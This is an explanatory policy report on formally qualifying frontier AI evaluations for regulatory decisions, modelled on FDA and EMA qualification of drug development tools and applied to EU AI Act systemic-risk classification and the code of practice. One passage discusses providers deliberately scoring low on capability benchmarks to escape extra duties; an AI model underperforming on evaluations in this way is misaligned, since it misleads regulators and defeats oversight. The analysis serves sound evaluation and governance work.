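# Regulatory decisions for which frontier AI evaluations could be formally qualified

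## What it means to qualify an evaluation for a decision

An AI evaluation is a test or study that uses a stated procedure and scoring method to measure what an AI model can do or tends to do. Companies and governments use evaluations when they decide how to handle frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Each decision depends on whether the evaluation is good enough for it. Drug regulators address the same problem with their own measuring tools through a procedure called qualification. The regulator examines a tool and publicly accepts it for one stated use. After that, anyone may rely on the tool for that use without proving again that it is suitable.

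### Frontier models and how people measure them

Frontier models include the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text and other data rather than programming each ability, so they often learn what a model can do only by testing it. Some tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring key. Others are red-teaming exercises, in which people try to get the model to behave harmfully.

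When testing for dangerous abilities, testers usually want to find the upper limit of what a model can do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes "maximal capability evaluations" for this purpose in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. Testers generally run them before the developer adds safeguards, and may use any prompting method, extra training or software that raises the score. The result therefore depends partly on the testers' skill and effort. It can also go out of date even if the model stays the same. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says its reasons to test include new tools connected to a model and new third-party software for running models as agents.

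Some laws and bills classify models by a cruder measure, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate it at six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text would take about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. One US bill set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to a summary by the software company ObjectSecurity. Compute is a convenient legal threshold because a developer can calculate it before testing the model. But two models trained with equal compute can differ a good deal in what they can do.

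### How a drug regulator qualifies a tool

A company testing a drug has to measure how ill its patients are, whether the drug harms them and whether the disease recedes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to judge the tools for these measurements only as part of each drug's file. According to its draft guidance for industry, *Biomarker Qualification* (2018), the agency began a qualification programme for biomarkers in 2007. A biomarker is a measurable characteristic of the body, such as blood pressure. In December 2016 Congress wrote qualification into law as section 507 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers biomarkers, assessments of how patients feel and function, and any other method or measure the agency finds useful.

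The procedure, set out in the U.S. Code's *Qualification of drug development tools*, runs through three submissions:

1. **Letter of intent.** The requestor, who may be a drug company or a research consortium, proposes a tool and a use for it.
2. **Qualification plan.** If the FDA accepts the letter, the requestor submits a plan for developing the evidence.
3. **Full qualification package.** If the FDA accepts the plan, the requestor submits the evidence itself. The agency reviews it and decides whether the tool is qualified.

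The FDA can decline a submission at any stage, but this is not a final ruling against the tool. A positive ruling means the tool and its proposed use "can be relied upon to have a specific interpretation and application" in developing and reviewing drugs.

Anyone may then use the tool in that way, whether or not they paid for the research behind it. A sponsor (the company that runs a trial and seeks approval for a drug) can generally include the tool's results in an application without the agency reconsidering whether the tool is suitable, according to the FDA's *Drug Development Tool Qualification Programs*. Qualification is optional. The FDA's *Drug Development Tool (DDT) qualification process* says that sponsors may use unqualified tools, which agency staff then review within the particular application. Qualification therefore helps most when many sponsors would otherwise have to defend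 the same tool separately.

Qualifying a tool does not approve any drug, and section 507 does not change the standards of evidence for approval. The FDA can also rescind or modify a qualification when new information undermines it. It must publish its decisions, the submitted evidence and a list of qualified tools. However, for tools that help develop certain medical countermeasures, such as those against pandemics, the agency may withhold information that could affect national security, but must publicly acknowledge that it has done so. Publishing a test of whether an AI model can help build a weapon would raise the same difficulty, because the questions and answers could be dangerous.

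Every part of the procedure depends on the context of use, which the U.S. Code defines as "the circumstances under which the drug development tool is to be used" in drug development and regulatory review. The FDA's draft guidance asks for more detail. For a biomarker, the context of use gives the category of biomarker and its proposed use, including, where appropriate, the purpose, the stage of development and the population or laboratory model. Each qualification effort should have a single context of use, which the requestor can later widen with more data. In the guidance's example, the agency first qualifies a biomarker for choosing a dose and then, once there is more evidence, as an endpoint, the measure used to judge whether a trial succeeds.

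### A worked example: AIM-NASH

AIM-NASH, made by the Boston company PathAI, is software that scores images of liver biopsies. It is the first AI tool that the FDA qualified for drug development, and the first AI-based method to receive a qualification opinion from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). AIM-NASH uses AI as the measuring instrument, whereas an evaluation of a frontier model tests the AI itself.

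MASH, formerly called NASH, is a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. Pathologists grade four features of a liver biopsy. Three of them make up an activity score from 0 to 8: fat (0 to 3), inflammation within the liver's lobules (0 to 3) and ballooning, a swelling of liver cells (0 to 2). They grade the fourth, scarring (fibrosis), separately, from stage 0 to stage 4 (cirrhosis). Experts often disagree on these grades. AIM-NASH produces all four grades from scanned slides.

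PathAI's initial submission to the FDA, *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)*, proposed its tool's scores as a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for a benefit to the patient. In Europe, the company first described the tool as an aid for assessing disease activity at screening and follow-up. The EMA's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) contains the more exact wording that regulators eventually agreed. It covers use in phase 2 and phase 3 trials of MASH drugs, with a single central pathologist and slides from one model of scanner.

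Investigators in those trials use the scores to decide whether a patient may enter and whether the treatment worked. MASH trials mostly take people with an activity score of at least 4 and fibrosis of stage 2 or above. To judge whether the treatment worked, investigators compare biopsies from before and after it. In a phase 3 trial of the drug resmetirom, for example, one measure of success was an improvement of at least one fibrosis stage with no worsening of the activity score.

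The pathologist checks that the sample is usable, looks for anything else of note, and accepts or rejects each score. The FDA (2025) states that "Pathologists are fully responsible for final interpretation". The workflow in the European opinion gives the tool more weight than this might suggest. A pathologist who differs from the tool by one point on a feature still signs off the case, and the slide goes to a second pathologist only if the difference is two points. In the main validation study, pathologists had one-stage disagreements with the tool in 15 to 22 per cent of cases and two-stage disagreements in fewer than 2 per cent. The EMA noticed the issue and advised sponsors to check whether a drug's apparent effect changes when human readings replace the tool's on the rejected slides.

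That study used more than 1,400 biopsies. Its reference standard, the independent measure of the truth, was the reading of two expert pathologists, with a third to settle disagreements. Agreement with that standard was scored on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Pathologists' scores rose from 0.41 unaided to 0.56 with the tool for ballooning, and from 0.30 to 0.42 for inflammation, but hardly changed for fat and fibrosis. The tool made two unreliable grades somewhat better and the others no worse, which was enough for the purpose.

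According to the EMA, qualification means that its committee can accept evidence from the tool as scientifically valid in future applications. This applies only to the locked version of the software, and major changes might require a new qualification. In the United States, according to PathAI's *A New Path Forward*, qualification covers enrolment and endpoint assessment for accelerated approval, which a drug can win based on a measure reasonably likely to predict benefit. PathAI (2025), which now calls the tool AIM-MASH AI Assist, also states that the tool is not for diagnosing patients.

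The EMA also excluded the onset of cirrhosis, which long-term trials may count as a final outcome, from AIM-NASH's context of use. The tool agreed with the reference standard on cirrhosis about as well as unaided pathologists did, but the study was not designed to confirm its accuracy for that outcome. The tool's reading of a slide therefore has regulatory standing for one decision but not for another.

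### Why the decision comes first

A test that sorts cases into two groups can make two kinds of error. An AI evaluation can pass a model it should have caught (a miss) or catch one it should have passed (a false alarm). AIM-NASH shows how the two can trade off. Compared with unaided pathologists, it correctly identified about nine more in every hundred biopsies that truly had stage 2 or 3 fibrosis, but it also wrongly assigned those stages to about nine more in every hundred of the other biopsies. At enrolment, this means that fewer suitable patients are turned away and more unsuitable ones are let in. When judging whether a drug works, the same errors could distort the count of patients who improved. The EMA had the company check for this by re-analysing two earlier trials, and the differences were small.

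The FDA's draft guidance notes that if a biomarker used to detect a drug's toxicity misses early harm, trial participants may suffer serious reactions. If it signals harm where none exists, a promising drug may never reach the people it would help. Running the biomarker alongside existing safety checks reduces both risks. In an earlier framework, described in RAPS's *FDA, NIH Unveil Initial Framework*, the FDA and the National Institutes of Health also ask developers to consider how often each error would occur and what its consequences would be.

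Some invented numbers show why frequency alone cannot settle whether a test is good enough. Suppose that 10 of 100 AI models are dangerous. An evaluation catches nine of them and misses one, and it raises false alarms on 18 of the 90 harmless models. Let M be the cost of passing one dangerous model and F the cost of catching one harmless model. The three available policies then cost:

- follow the evaluation: M + 18F
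- pass every model: 10M
- catch every model: 90F

Following the evaluation beats passing everything only if M is more than twice F, and beats catching everything only if M is less than 72 times F. Outside that range, the decision-maker does better to ignore the evaluation.

Suppose a model that fails the evaluation gets two more weeks of testing. F is then small, a miss might be thousands of times worse, and the sensible policy is to give every model the extra tests. If failing means a ban from the market, F is far larger and the ratio of M to F may fall inside the range, so the evaluation becomes useful. If a later check would stop nearly every dangerous model anyway, M may drop below twice F, and the evaluation is again not worth following. The test's accuracy is the same in all three cases, so nobody can judge whether it is good enough without knowing what happens to a model that fails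 it.

Researchers who build AI evaluations have reached a similar view. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a scheme for documenting evaluations, is based partly on the observation that a measurement can suit one purpose but not another. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to specify which decisions depend on a test before they start building it.

### No frontier AI evaluation has been through this

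As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have qualified a frontier model evaluation in this sense. Nobody seems to have published an outright proposal for it, although several authors have come close.

The nearest is *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which takes two ideas from drug trials. The first is statistical power. A trial that finds no harm supports a claim of safety only as strong as its chance of detecting harm. By the usual rule of thumb, 300 independent tests without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million tests. The second idea is that a stand-in measure is valid only if it predicts the real outcome in the population of interest. According to the paper, existing public benchmarks could already meet the standard for harms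 that occur often.

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) discusses the FDA's concept of a context of use alongside Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of certain models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools. It finds that regulators treat evaluation as indispensable but leave its content largely unspecified. Still, several provisions of the AI Act already include benchmarks, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), which calls for benchmarks to be scrutinised as much as the models they test.

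For some risks, there may be few evaluations to qualify. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, none of which covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. The analysis covered only benchmarks, so the gap may be narrower once other kinds of tests are counted. It is also unclear which body could qualify evaluations. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's review of a regulatory framework that OpenAI had proposed to policymakers, found that the framework's measurement methods, thresholds and assessor institutions were far less specified than its legal structure.

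### Six questions for each decision

A context of use for an AI evaluation has to name a real decision, and six questions show whether a decision is definite enough to name. The table gives the answers for the two decisions that AIM-NASH serves.

| Question | Entry to a trial | Judging the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The trial's investigators, under its protocol | The drug regulator |
| What quantity is measured? | Activity score and fibrosis stage before treatment | Change in those scores after treatment |
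| What result changes the decision? | Scores outside the entry criteria | Too small a difference from placebo in the share of patients who improve |
| What follows for the developer? | It gains or loses a participant | Its drug moves towards approval or stalls |
| What does each kind of error cost? | A miss turns away a suitable patient; a false alarm admits an unsuitable one | A miss hides a real benefit; a false alarm credits a drug with a benefit it lacks |
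| Does the evaluation settle the matter or only inform it? | It informs a pathologist, whose scores are then checked against the criteria | It informs a pathologist, and the regulator weighs the trial with other evidence |

For a frontier model, "the developer" is the company that built it, and the consequence might be extra paperwork, a duty to add safeguards or a delayed release. The third question tends to be the hardest for AI because it requires a threshold. If a law requires a company to evaluate its model but no result would change anything, there is no decision for which the evaluation could be qualified.

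The last two questions have close counterparts in a framework the FDA proposed in January 2025 for AI models whose output supports decisions about drugs. It rates a model by "decision consequence", the harm from a wrong decision, and "model influence", the weight of the model's output relative to other evidence. Smith, Fakhouri and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Considerations for Using Artificial Intelligence Models to Reduce Sample Sizes*, apply both ratings to software that predicts how patients would fare without treatment, which lets a trial recruit fewer people. They rate the decision consequence as low, because a trial that is somewhat too small may fail to show a real benefit but remains valid and safe. The model influence ranges from low to high, depending on how many participants the sponsor cuts because of the predictions.

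An AI evaluation can vary in the same way. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* distinguishes results that experts analyze from automatic verdicts that go to the decision-maker without further scrutiny. Experts may notice that a test went wrong and order another. Any miss or false alarm in an automatic verdict affects the decision directly, so the evaluation has to be much more accurate before anyone should rely on it.

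## Classifying a model as a systemic risk under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Since August 2025 it has placed duties on providers, the companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market. Every provider has to document its models. Providers of models "with systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and secure them against attack. This classification is a natural candidate for a qualified evaluation because the Act mentions benchmarks as one way to make it.

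### How the classification works

The classification depends on two definitions in Article 3. A systemic risk is a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that could cause large-scale harm to things such as public health, security or fundamental rights. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

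Under *Article 51*, a model is classified as a systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical methods, "including indicators and benchmarks", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total, so nobody needs to test it first.

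The procedure, which appears in full in the European Commission's *Article 52*, has five parts:

1. **Notification.** The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the high-impact condition, or of learning that it will. Companies allocate computing power before training starts, so they can often tell in advance, a point made in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*.
2. **Rebuttal.** With its notification, the provider may argue that its model, "exceptionally", presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the group.
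3. **Designation.** The Commission may add a model itself, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It may also designate a model that the provider failed to notify.
4. **Reassessment.** The provider of a designated model may ask the Commission to look again after six months, if it has new and objective reasons.
5. **Publication.** The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

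The scientific panel consists of independent experts who support the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Article 90, as adopted in 2024, lets the panel send the office a reasoned alert when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. Article 52, however, mentions only alerts about a concrete risk as grounds for designation. This matters little in practice because the Commission can designate a model without any alert.

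When it designates a model, the Commission has to consider the criteria listed in Better Regulation's *Annex XIII*. These cover the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the kinds of input and output the model handles, "the benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities of the model" (including its autonomy and the tools it can use), and the model's reach. The 2024 text presumes that reach is high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. The annex gives no weights, so a benchmark result is one consideration among several.

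The Commission can change much of this through delegated acts, which take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects. It can amend the compute threshold, rewrite the Annex XIII criteria and "supplement benchmarks and indicators". The last power comes close to qualification, because the Commission could use it to name an evaluation and a score that counts as high-impact. Article 51 currently specifies neither.

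### What the Commission has done so far

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have designated any model or adopted a delegated act on classification. Its page on Article 52 and its overview, *AI Act*, mention neither. A model above 10²⁵ operations enters the systemic-risk group without a designation, so the group may still have members.

A delegated act does not seem to have been a priority either. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that an internal Commission document had de-prioritised the rules on criteria for designating a model. In August the Commission designated ChatGPT, but under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*).

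The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change these articles. The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) skip from Article 50 to Article 56, and the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* still has the compute threshold of 10²⁵. The amending regulation also does not suspend or postpone the duties on general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*. The AI Office gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Classification therefore has consequences now, but compute is the only definite test for it.

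### Three openings for an evaluation

A model can have high-impact capabilities while staying below the Act's compute threshold, because better data, better training methods and training on a stronger model's outputs all reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Such a model still counts as a systemic-risk model, and its provider must still notify the Commission. But without an agreed benchmark or score, a provider has little reason to conclude that its own model is advanced enough. A qualified evaluation would give providers a definite test and give the Commission grounds to investigate a model whose provider had not notified it.

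A provider whose model exceeds the compute threshold could use an evaluation to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow providers to do this with evidence about the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). However, the provider has to send its arguments with the notification, which may be due before training ends. In that case, it can offer only a forecast or results from an unfinished version of the model.

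An evaluation could also support a provider's request to reassess a designated model. The provider would have to show that newer models have overtaken it, even if its own score has not changed, so the comparison models matter as much as the model itself. Article 52 allows such requests only for models that the Commission has designated on the Annex XIII criteria, so no provider seems able to make one yet.

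The table applies the six questions from the previous section.

| Question | Finding a capable model below the line | Rebutting the presumption | Reassessing a designated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission |
| What quantity is measured? | General capability against the most advanced models | The same, perhaps as a forecast | The same, against newer models |
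| What result changes the decision? | A score at or above the line | A score clearly below it | A score that has fallen below it |
| What follows for the developer? | Scrutiny, then perhaps extra duties | Release from the extra duties | Release from the extra duties |
| What does each kind of error cost? | A miss leaves an advanced model without the extra duties; a false alarm costs an inquiry | A miss lifts the duties from an advanced model; a false alarm keeps them on a lesser one | As for rebuttal, with at least six months until the next request |
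| Does the evaluation settle the matter? | No, it starts an assessment | It could come close | No, the other criteria still count |

Of the three, finding capable models below the threshold requires the least from the evaluation, because the Commission would still examine a model before designating it. The panel could also alert the Commission to a model that the evaluation missed. In a rebuttal, a company might avoid its duties for a powerful model because of one low score, probably from a test it ran itself.

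### Measuring capability with a basket of benchmarks

The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's science service, has published six studies by outside experts on how to apply these rules. They cover compute thresholds, reach, benchmarks and the preliminary question of whether a model is general-purpose. They are advice and do not state the Commission's position.

The most detailed proposal for measuring high-impact capability is Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren's *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Their method combines several existing benchmarks into one score and compares it with a reference model's score. They demonstrated it on 33 models and four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (questions on many academic subjects), GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), MATH-level-5 (hard mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks).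 For real use, they would add two benchmarks that test models as agents on longer software and machine-learning tasks.

They set the weights using principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the weighted combination of scores that best captures how the models differ. This combination accounted for 69 per cent of the variation, and they interpret it as general capability. To score a model, testers write each benchmark result as a fraction and multiply it by its weight: 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.30 for MATH-level-5 and 1.98 for HumanEval. They then add the four products and subtract 5.25.

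The paper uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model and describes this choice as arbitrary. GPT-4o's results of 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902 give a score of about 0.99, allowing for rounding in the weights. Nine of the 33 models, including GPT-4o, scored at least that high.

Their table also shows that training compute and capability can diverge widely. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, scored 1.83 and 1.11, both above the line. At six operations per parameter per token, the developers' published figures imply that V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train (37 billion parameters in use for each token, 14.8 trillion tokens) and Qwen about 7.8 × 10²⁴ (72 billion parameters, 18 trillion tokens), both below the Act's threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold, but scored only 0.52. If GPT-4o were the right reference, the Act's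 presumption would have missed both Chinese models and wrongly included Llama.

However, the scores are not precise enough to settle close cases. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just under the threshold. An extra 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond, or three or four of its 198 questions, would have lifted it over. To test how stable their ranking was, Hobbhahn and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of five percentage points to the benchmark results. The agreement they report between the old and new rankings implies that about 23 of the 528 pairs of models changed places. The overall order is therefore fairly robust, but a legal threshold also requires accurate scores for the few models close to it.

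A more serious error affected DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3. It came 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. The paper points this out and describes the exercise as a proof of concept. But it also proposes testing in tiers to save money, and under its illustrative cut-offs a model that scores below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. R1 scored 50 per cent, so it would have been wrongly excused from further testing at the first step unless somebody had read its answers.

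Providers might also score low on purpose to avoid the extra duties. The proposal would ban training on the test questions and specify exactly how to run each test. If the regulator got much better results using the provider's stated methods, the regulator's results would count. Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect concern for reputation to deter cheating, because customers read the same benchmarks. That seems plausible for a company that sells its model on its abilities, but less so for one that reports results for one configuration to the regulator and advertises another.

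The paper does not claim that the method, even if all this worked, would be suitable for classifying models under Article 51, a question it leaves outside its scope. In drug regulation terms, the paper describes a tool and shows that it runs, but does not yet propose a context of use.

### Safety benchmarks as a second trigger

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes two triggers for classification, high general capability and a demonstrated tendency towards specific harms, because a capability score does not show how readily a model causes harm. All models would take a cheap capability test, with a check for signs of manipulation and loss of control. Only those that crossed a threshold or were meant for high-risk fields, such as medical diagnosis, would take more expensive safety tests.

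Vanschoren's study, a review that tested no models, found that safety benchmarks are at an earlier stage than capability benchmarks. One survey listed 144 safety benchmarks, but many cover only a narrow aspect of safety, and many contain questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Tests for cyberattacks were fairly mature, while those for manipulation and loss of control had only begun to appear. One manipulation test has an AI try to persuade another AI to send it money. AI Luminate is a broader set of tests covering 12 kinds of hazard, but it also leaves some harms out. Many models failed its tests more than 10 per cent of the time.

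The second trigger also fits the law less well. Article 51 refers to capabilities or an equivalent impact, and the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. A weak model with a strong tendency to cause harm could probably be classified as a systemic risk only through designation, and the Commission would have to argue that its impact was equivalent. A capability evaluation is therefore the more likely candidate for qualification, on both legal and scientific grounds.

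### The frontier moves

Capability is easier to match to the legal text, but the text defines it by comparison with other models. The European Commission describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from others with an equivalent impact. An unchanged model that had high-impact capabilities in 2024 may therefore no longer count as having them, whereas a liver biopsy that showed stage 2 fibrosis in 2020 would still be stage 2 today.

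In the table from Hobbhahn and colleagues, the size of the group depends heavily on the reference model. By July 2025, five months after gathering their data, they considered OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 a more realistic choice than GPT-4o. The table gives o1-preview, an early version of o1, a score of 2.79. Using that score as the threshold would shrink the group from nine models to two.

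The definition does not settle how capable a model must be to qualify. On a strict reading, a model must be as capable as the very best to "match or exceed" the most advanced models. On a looser reading, it need only be as capable as the weakest member of a leading group. Hobbhahn and colleagues adopt the looser reading and leave the choice of reference model to the regulator, who would weigh legal and policy considerations as well as risk.

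The standard also has to be independent of the evaluation. If the Commission picked the leading group by benchmark scores, an evaluation built from those benchmarks would agree with it automatically, so the agreement would not show that the evaluation was valid. A better standard might come from experts who compare models on long, unfamiliar tasks without seeing their benchmark results. These comparisons would be slow and expensive, but the Commission would need them only to validate the evaluation, not to use it.

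Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning too easy to separate the best models. The proposal treats a benchmark as saturated when the top three models are within one percentage point of the maximum. According to the proposal, HumanEval might have reached that point by May 2025. It recommends revising the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. A delegated act would struggle to keep up, because the objection period alone could take six months. Article 97, in the 2024 text, gives Parliament and the Council three months to object, and either can extend that by another three.

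The Commission could avoid this problem by qualifying a procedure instead of a fixed cut-off. The qualification would cover how testers choose benchmarks, run them and combine the scores. The Commission would publish the reference score separately, with a date. Whenever testers replaced a benchmark, they would run the old and new versions on the same models to check that the results agreed. Drug regulators that qualify a locked version of a tool have no exact equivalent to this arrangement, although the FDA can modify a qualification.

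Because the compute threshold stays at 10²⁵, it takes in more models as companies train with more compute, including many that are far from the frontier. The European Commission must adjust the threshold when necessary to keep pace with technology, according to its *General FAQ*. Until it does, the presumption will cover more models that don't meet the definition behind it, and more providers will have grounds for a rebuttal.

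### A draft context of use

For finding capable models below the compute line, a context of use might read as follows:

- **What it measures:** the general capability of a text-based general-purpose model, expressed as one score from a stated basket of benchmarks run in a stated configuration.
- **Which models:** models on the EU market with known or estimated training compute of 10²⁵ operations or less. It excludes specialised models, such as those trained on biological sequences.
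- **Which decision:** whether the AI Office opens an assessment that could lead to designation under Article 52.
- **What result counts:** a score at or above the reference score that the Commission has published for the current half-year.
- **Who runs it:** the AI Office or a tester it appoints, who also reads a sample of the model's answers and repeats the test if technical faults have lowered the score.
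- **What it may not be used for:** showing that a model presents no systemic risk, or supporting a rebuttal or a reassessment.

The last item excludes the evaluation from decisions in which missing an advanced model would do the most harm. A model that scored below the threshold would keep its current status, and the Commission could still designate it on other grounds, such as its reach. Reading the answers would guard against a failure like the one with DeepSeek-R1. For such a limited use, the Commission might accept an evaluation that missed one advanced model in ten. The next problem is to show that the miss rate is no higher than that.

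### How many models it takes to validate the evaluation

Suppose that testers run the evaluation on n models known to belong to the group, and it catches every one. As with a run of safety tests without a failure, the true miss rate could still be above zero. If the evaluation misses a fraction p of such models, its chance of catching all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that remains plausible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is the p for which that chance is 5 per cent:

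p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Models tested, all caught | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |

To support a miss rate of at most one in ten, the testers would need about 30 advanced models and no misses. One miss among 59 models would raise the upper limit on the miss rate from 5 to about 8 per cent. To bring it back to 5 per cent, they would need 93 models in total, with no further misses.

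The group may never contain that many models at once, since by definition it includes only the most advanced. In the Joint Research Centre example, nine models were at or above the threshold. Even if experts had independently confirmed that all nine belonged there, the result would have been compatible with a miss rate of 28 per cent.

Even that figure is too favourable, because the formula assumes that the models are independent cases. The nine models came from only five developers, and four of the models were OpenAI's. Models in one family tend to share training data, design and fine-tuning methods, and often format their answers in the same way. An evaluation that works on one model will therefore probably work on others in its family, so testing them adds little evidence. A shared feature, such as writing long chains of reasoning before answering, could also make the evaluation fail on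 the whole family. At the extreme, each developer counts as one case, which leaves five cases and a limit of 45 per cent.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for less extreme cases. If each family has m models and results within a family have correlation r, n models provide about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. Thirty models from five developers, six from each, with a correlation of 0.5, are therefore equivalent to between eight and nine independent models. The highest plausible miss rate is then about 30 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent for 30 independent models. Results may also be correlated across developers, since one may train its model on the outputs of another's.

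Testers could get a larger sample than any one year provides by running the evaluation on models from earlier years and comparing each with the frontier of its own time. They would need working copies of the old models and benchmark questions that none of those models had seen in training.

The sample would also have to resemble the models the evaluation is meant for, which in the draft context of use are efficient models below the compute threshold. Large flagship models are easy to obtain and recognise as advanced, but most are above the threshold, where the presumption already applies. Of the nine models in the example, published figures place only DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B below it. With both correctly identified, the miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 78 per cent.

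## Judging a provider's risk assessment under the EU code of practice

*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) places extra duties on providers of models in the systemic-risk class. They must evaluate these models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes adversarial testing such as red-teaming, and use the results to identify and reduce systemic risks.

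The EU has not yet adopted any standardised protocols of this kind. Until a European standard appears, providers may rely on a code of practice to show that they comply. A provider that follows neither must propose its own adequate means of showing compliance for the Commission to assess.

### From identifying a risk to releasing a model

In the code's Safety and Security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, turn Article 55 into ten commitments with numbered measures. Signing is voluntary. A signatory works through five main steps before it puts a model on the market:

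1. **Identify the risks (Measures 2.1 and 2.2).** The provider always considers four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents, loss of human control, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It looks for others too, and writes scenarios of how each could come about.
2. **Analyse them (Measures 3.1 to 3.5).** It tests the model, gathers other information, such as records of past incidents, and estimates the probability and severity of harm. The estimate can be as rough as "moderate".
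3. **Set risk tiers (Measure 4.1).** These are levels of risk defined mainly by what a model can do. They must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
4. **Decide whether the risk is acceptable (Measures 4.1 and 4.2).** The provider includes a safety margin, partly in case its tests failed to bring out the model's full ability. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, hold back or restrict the model as necessary, and assess it again.
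5. **Report to the AI Office (Measures 7.1 to 7.7).** The provider sends its reasons, all the relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, although the office may accept an interim version first and the rest up to 15 business days later.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. The chapter is much clearer about the process than about the tests. Measure 3.2 gives examples of methods, such as benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies (which compare what people can do with and without a model's help), but doesn't specify any test or score.

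### Two decisions about one assessment

The provider decides whether to proceed with the model, and the Commission decides whether the provider's assessment was adequate. The model will often already be on the market by then, because the code does not require providers to wait for the AI Office to agree with their reports.

| Question | Whether to proceed | Whether the assessment was adequate |
|---|---|---|
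| Who decides? | The provider | The Commission, through the AI Office |
| What quantity is measured? | A dangerous capability or tendency, and how well safeguards hold | The same, tested again by the AI Office or its experts |
| What result changes the decision? | One that reaches a tier the provider considers unacceptable, after the safety margin | One much worse than the provider reported; no figure exists |
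| What follows for the developer? | Release, more safeguards or no release | No action, required safeguards, withdrawal or a fine |
| What does each kind of error cost? | A miss releases a dangerous model; a false alarm delays or restricts a harmless one | A miss leaves a poor assessment in place; a false alarm penalises a sound one |
| Does the evaluation settle the matter? | No, the provider also weighs scenarios and other evidence | No, the Commission also considers the provider's documents and reply |

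### An accepted way to meet the testing duty

A provider could use a qualified evaluation to meet part of its duty under Article 55. The provider would still have to run the evaluation properly and act on the result, but the AI Office could not later object that the evaluation was unsuitable.

At present a provider has to defend each test separately. Appendix 3.1 requires internal validity (accurate results within the test setting), external validity (results that indicate how the model behaves elsewhere) and reproducibility. Under the glossary, documentation of the test environment and how it differs from the real world counts as evidence of external validity. Drug regulators expect more than documentation; PathAI, for example, had to compare AIM-NASH's scores with independent readings by expert pathologists.

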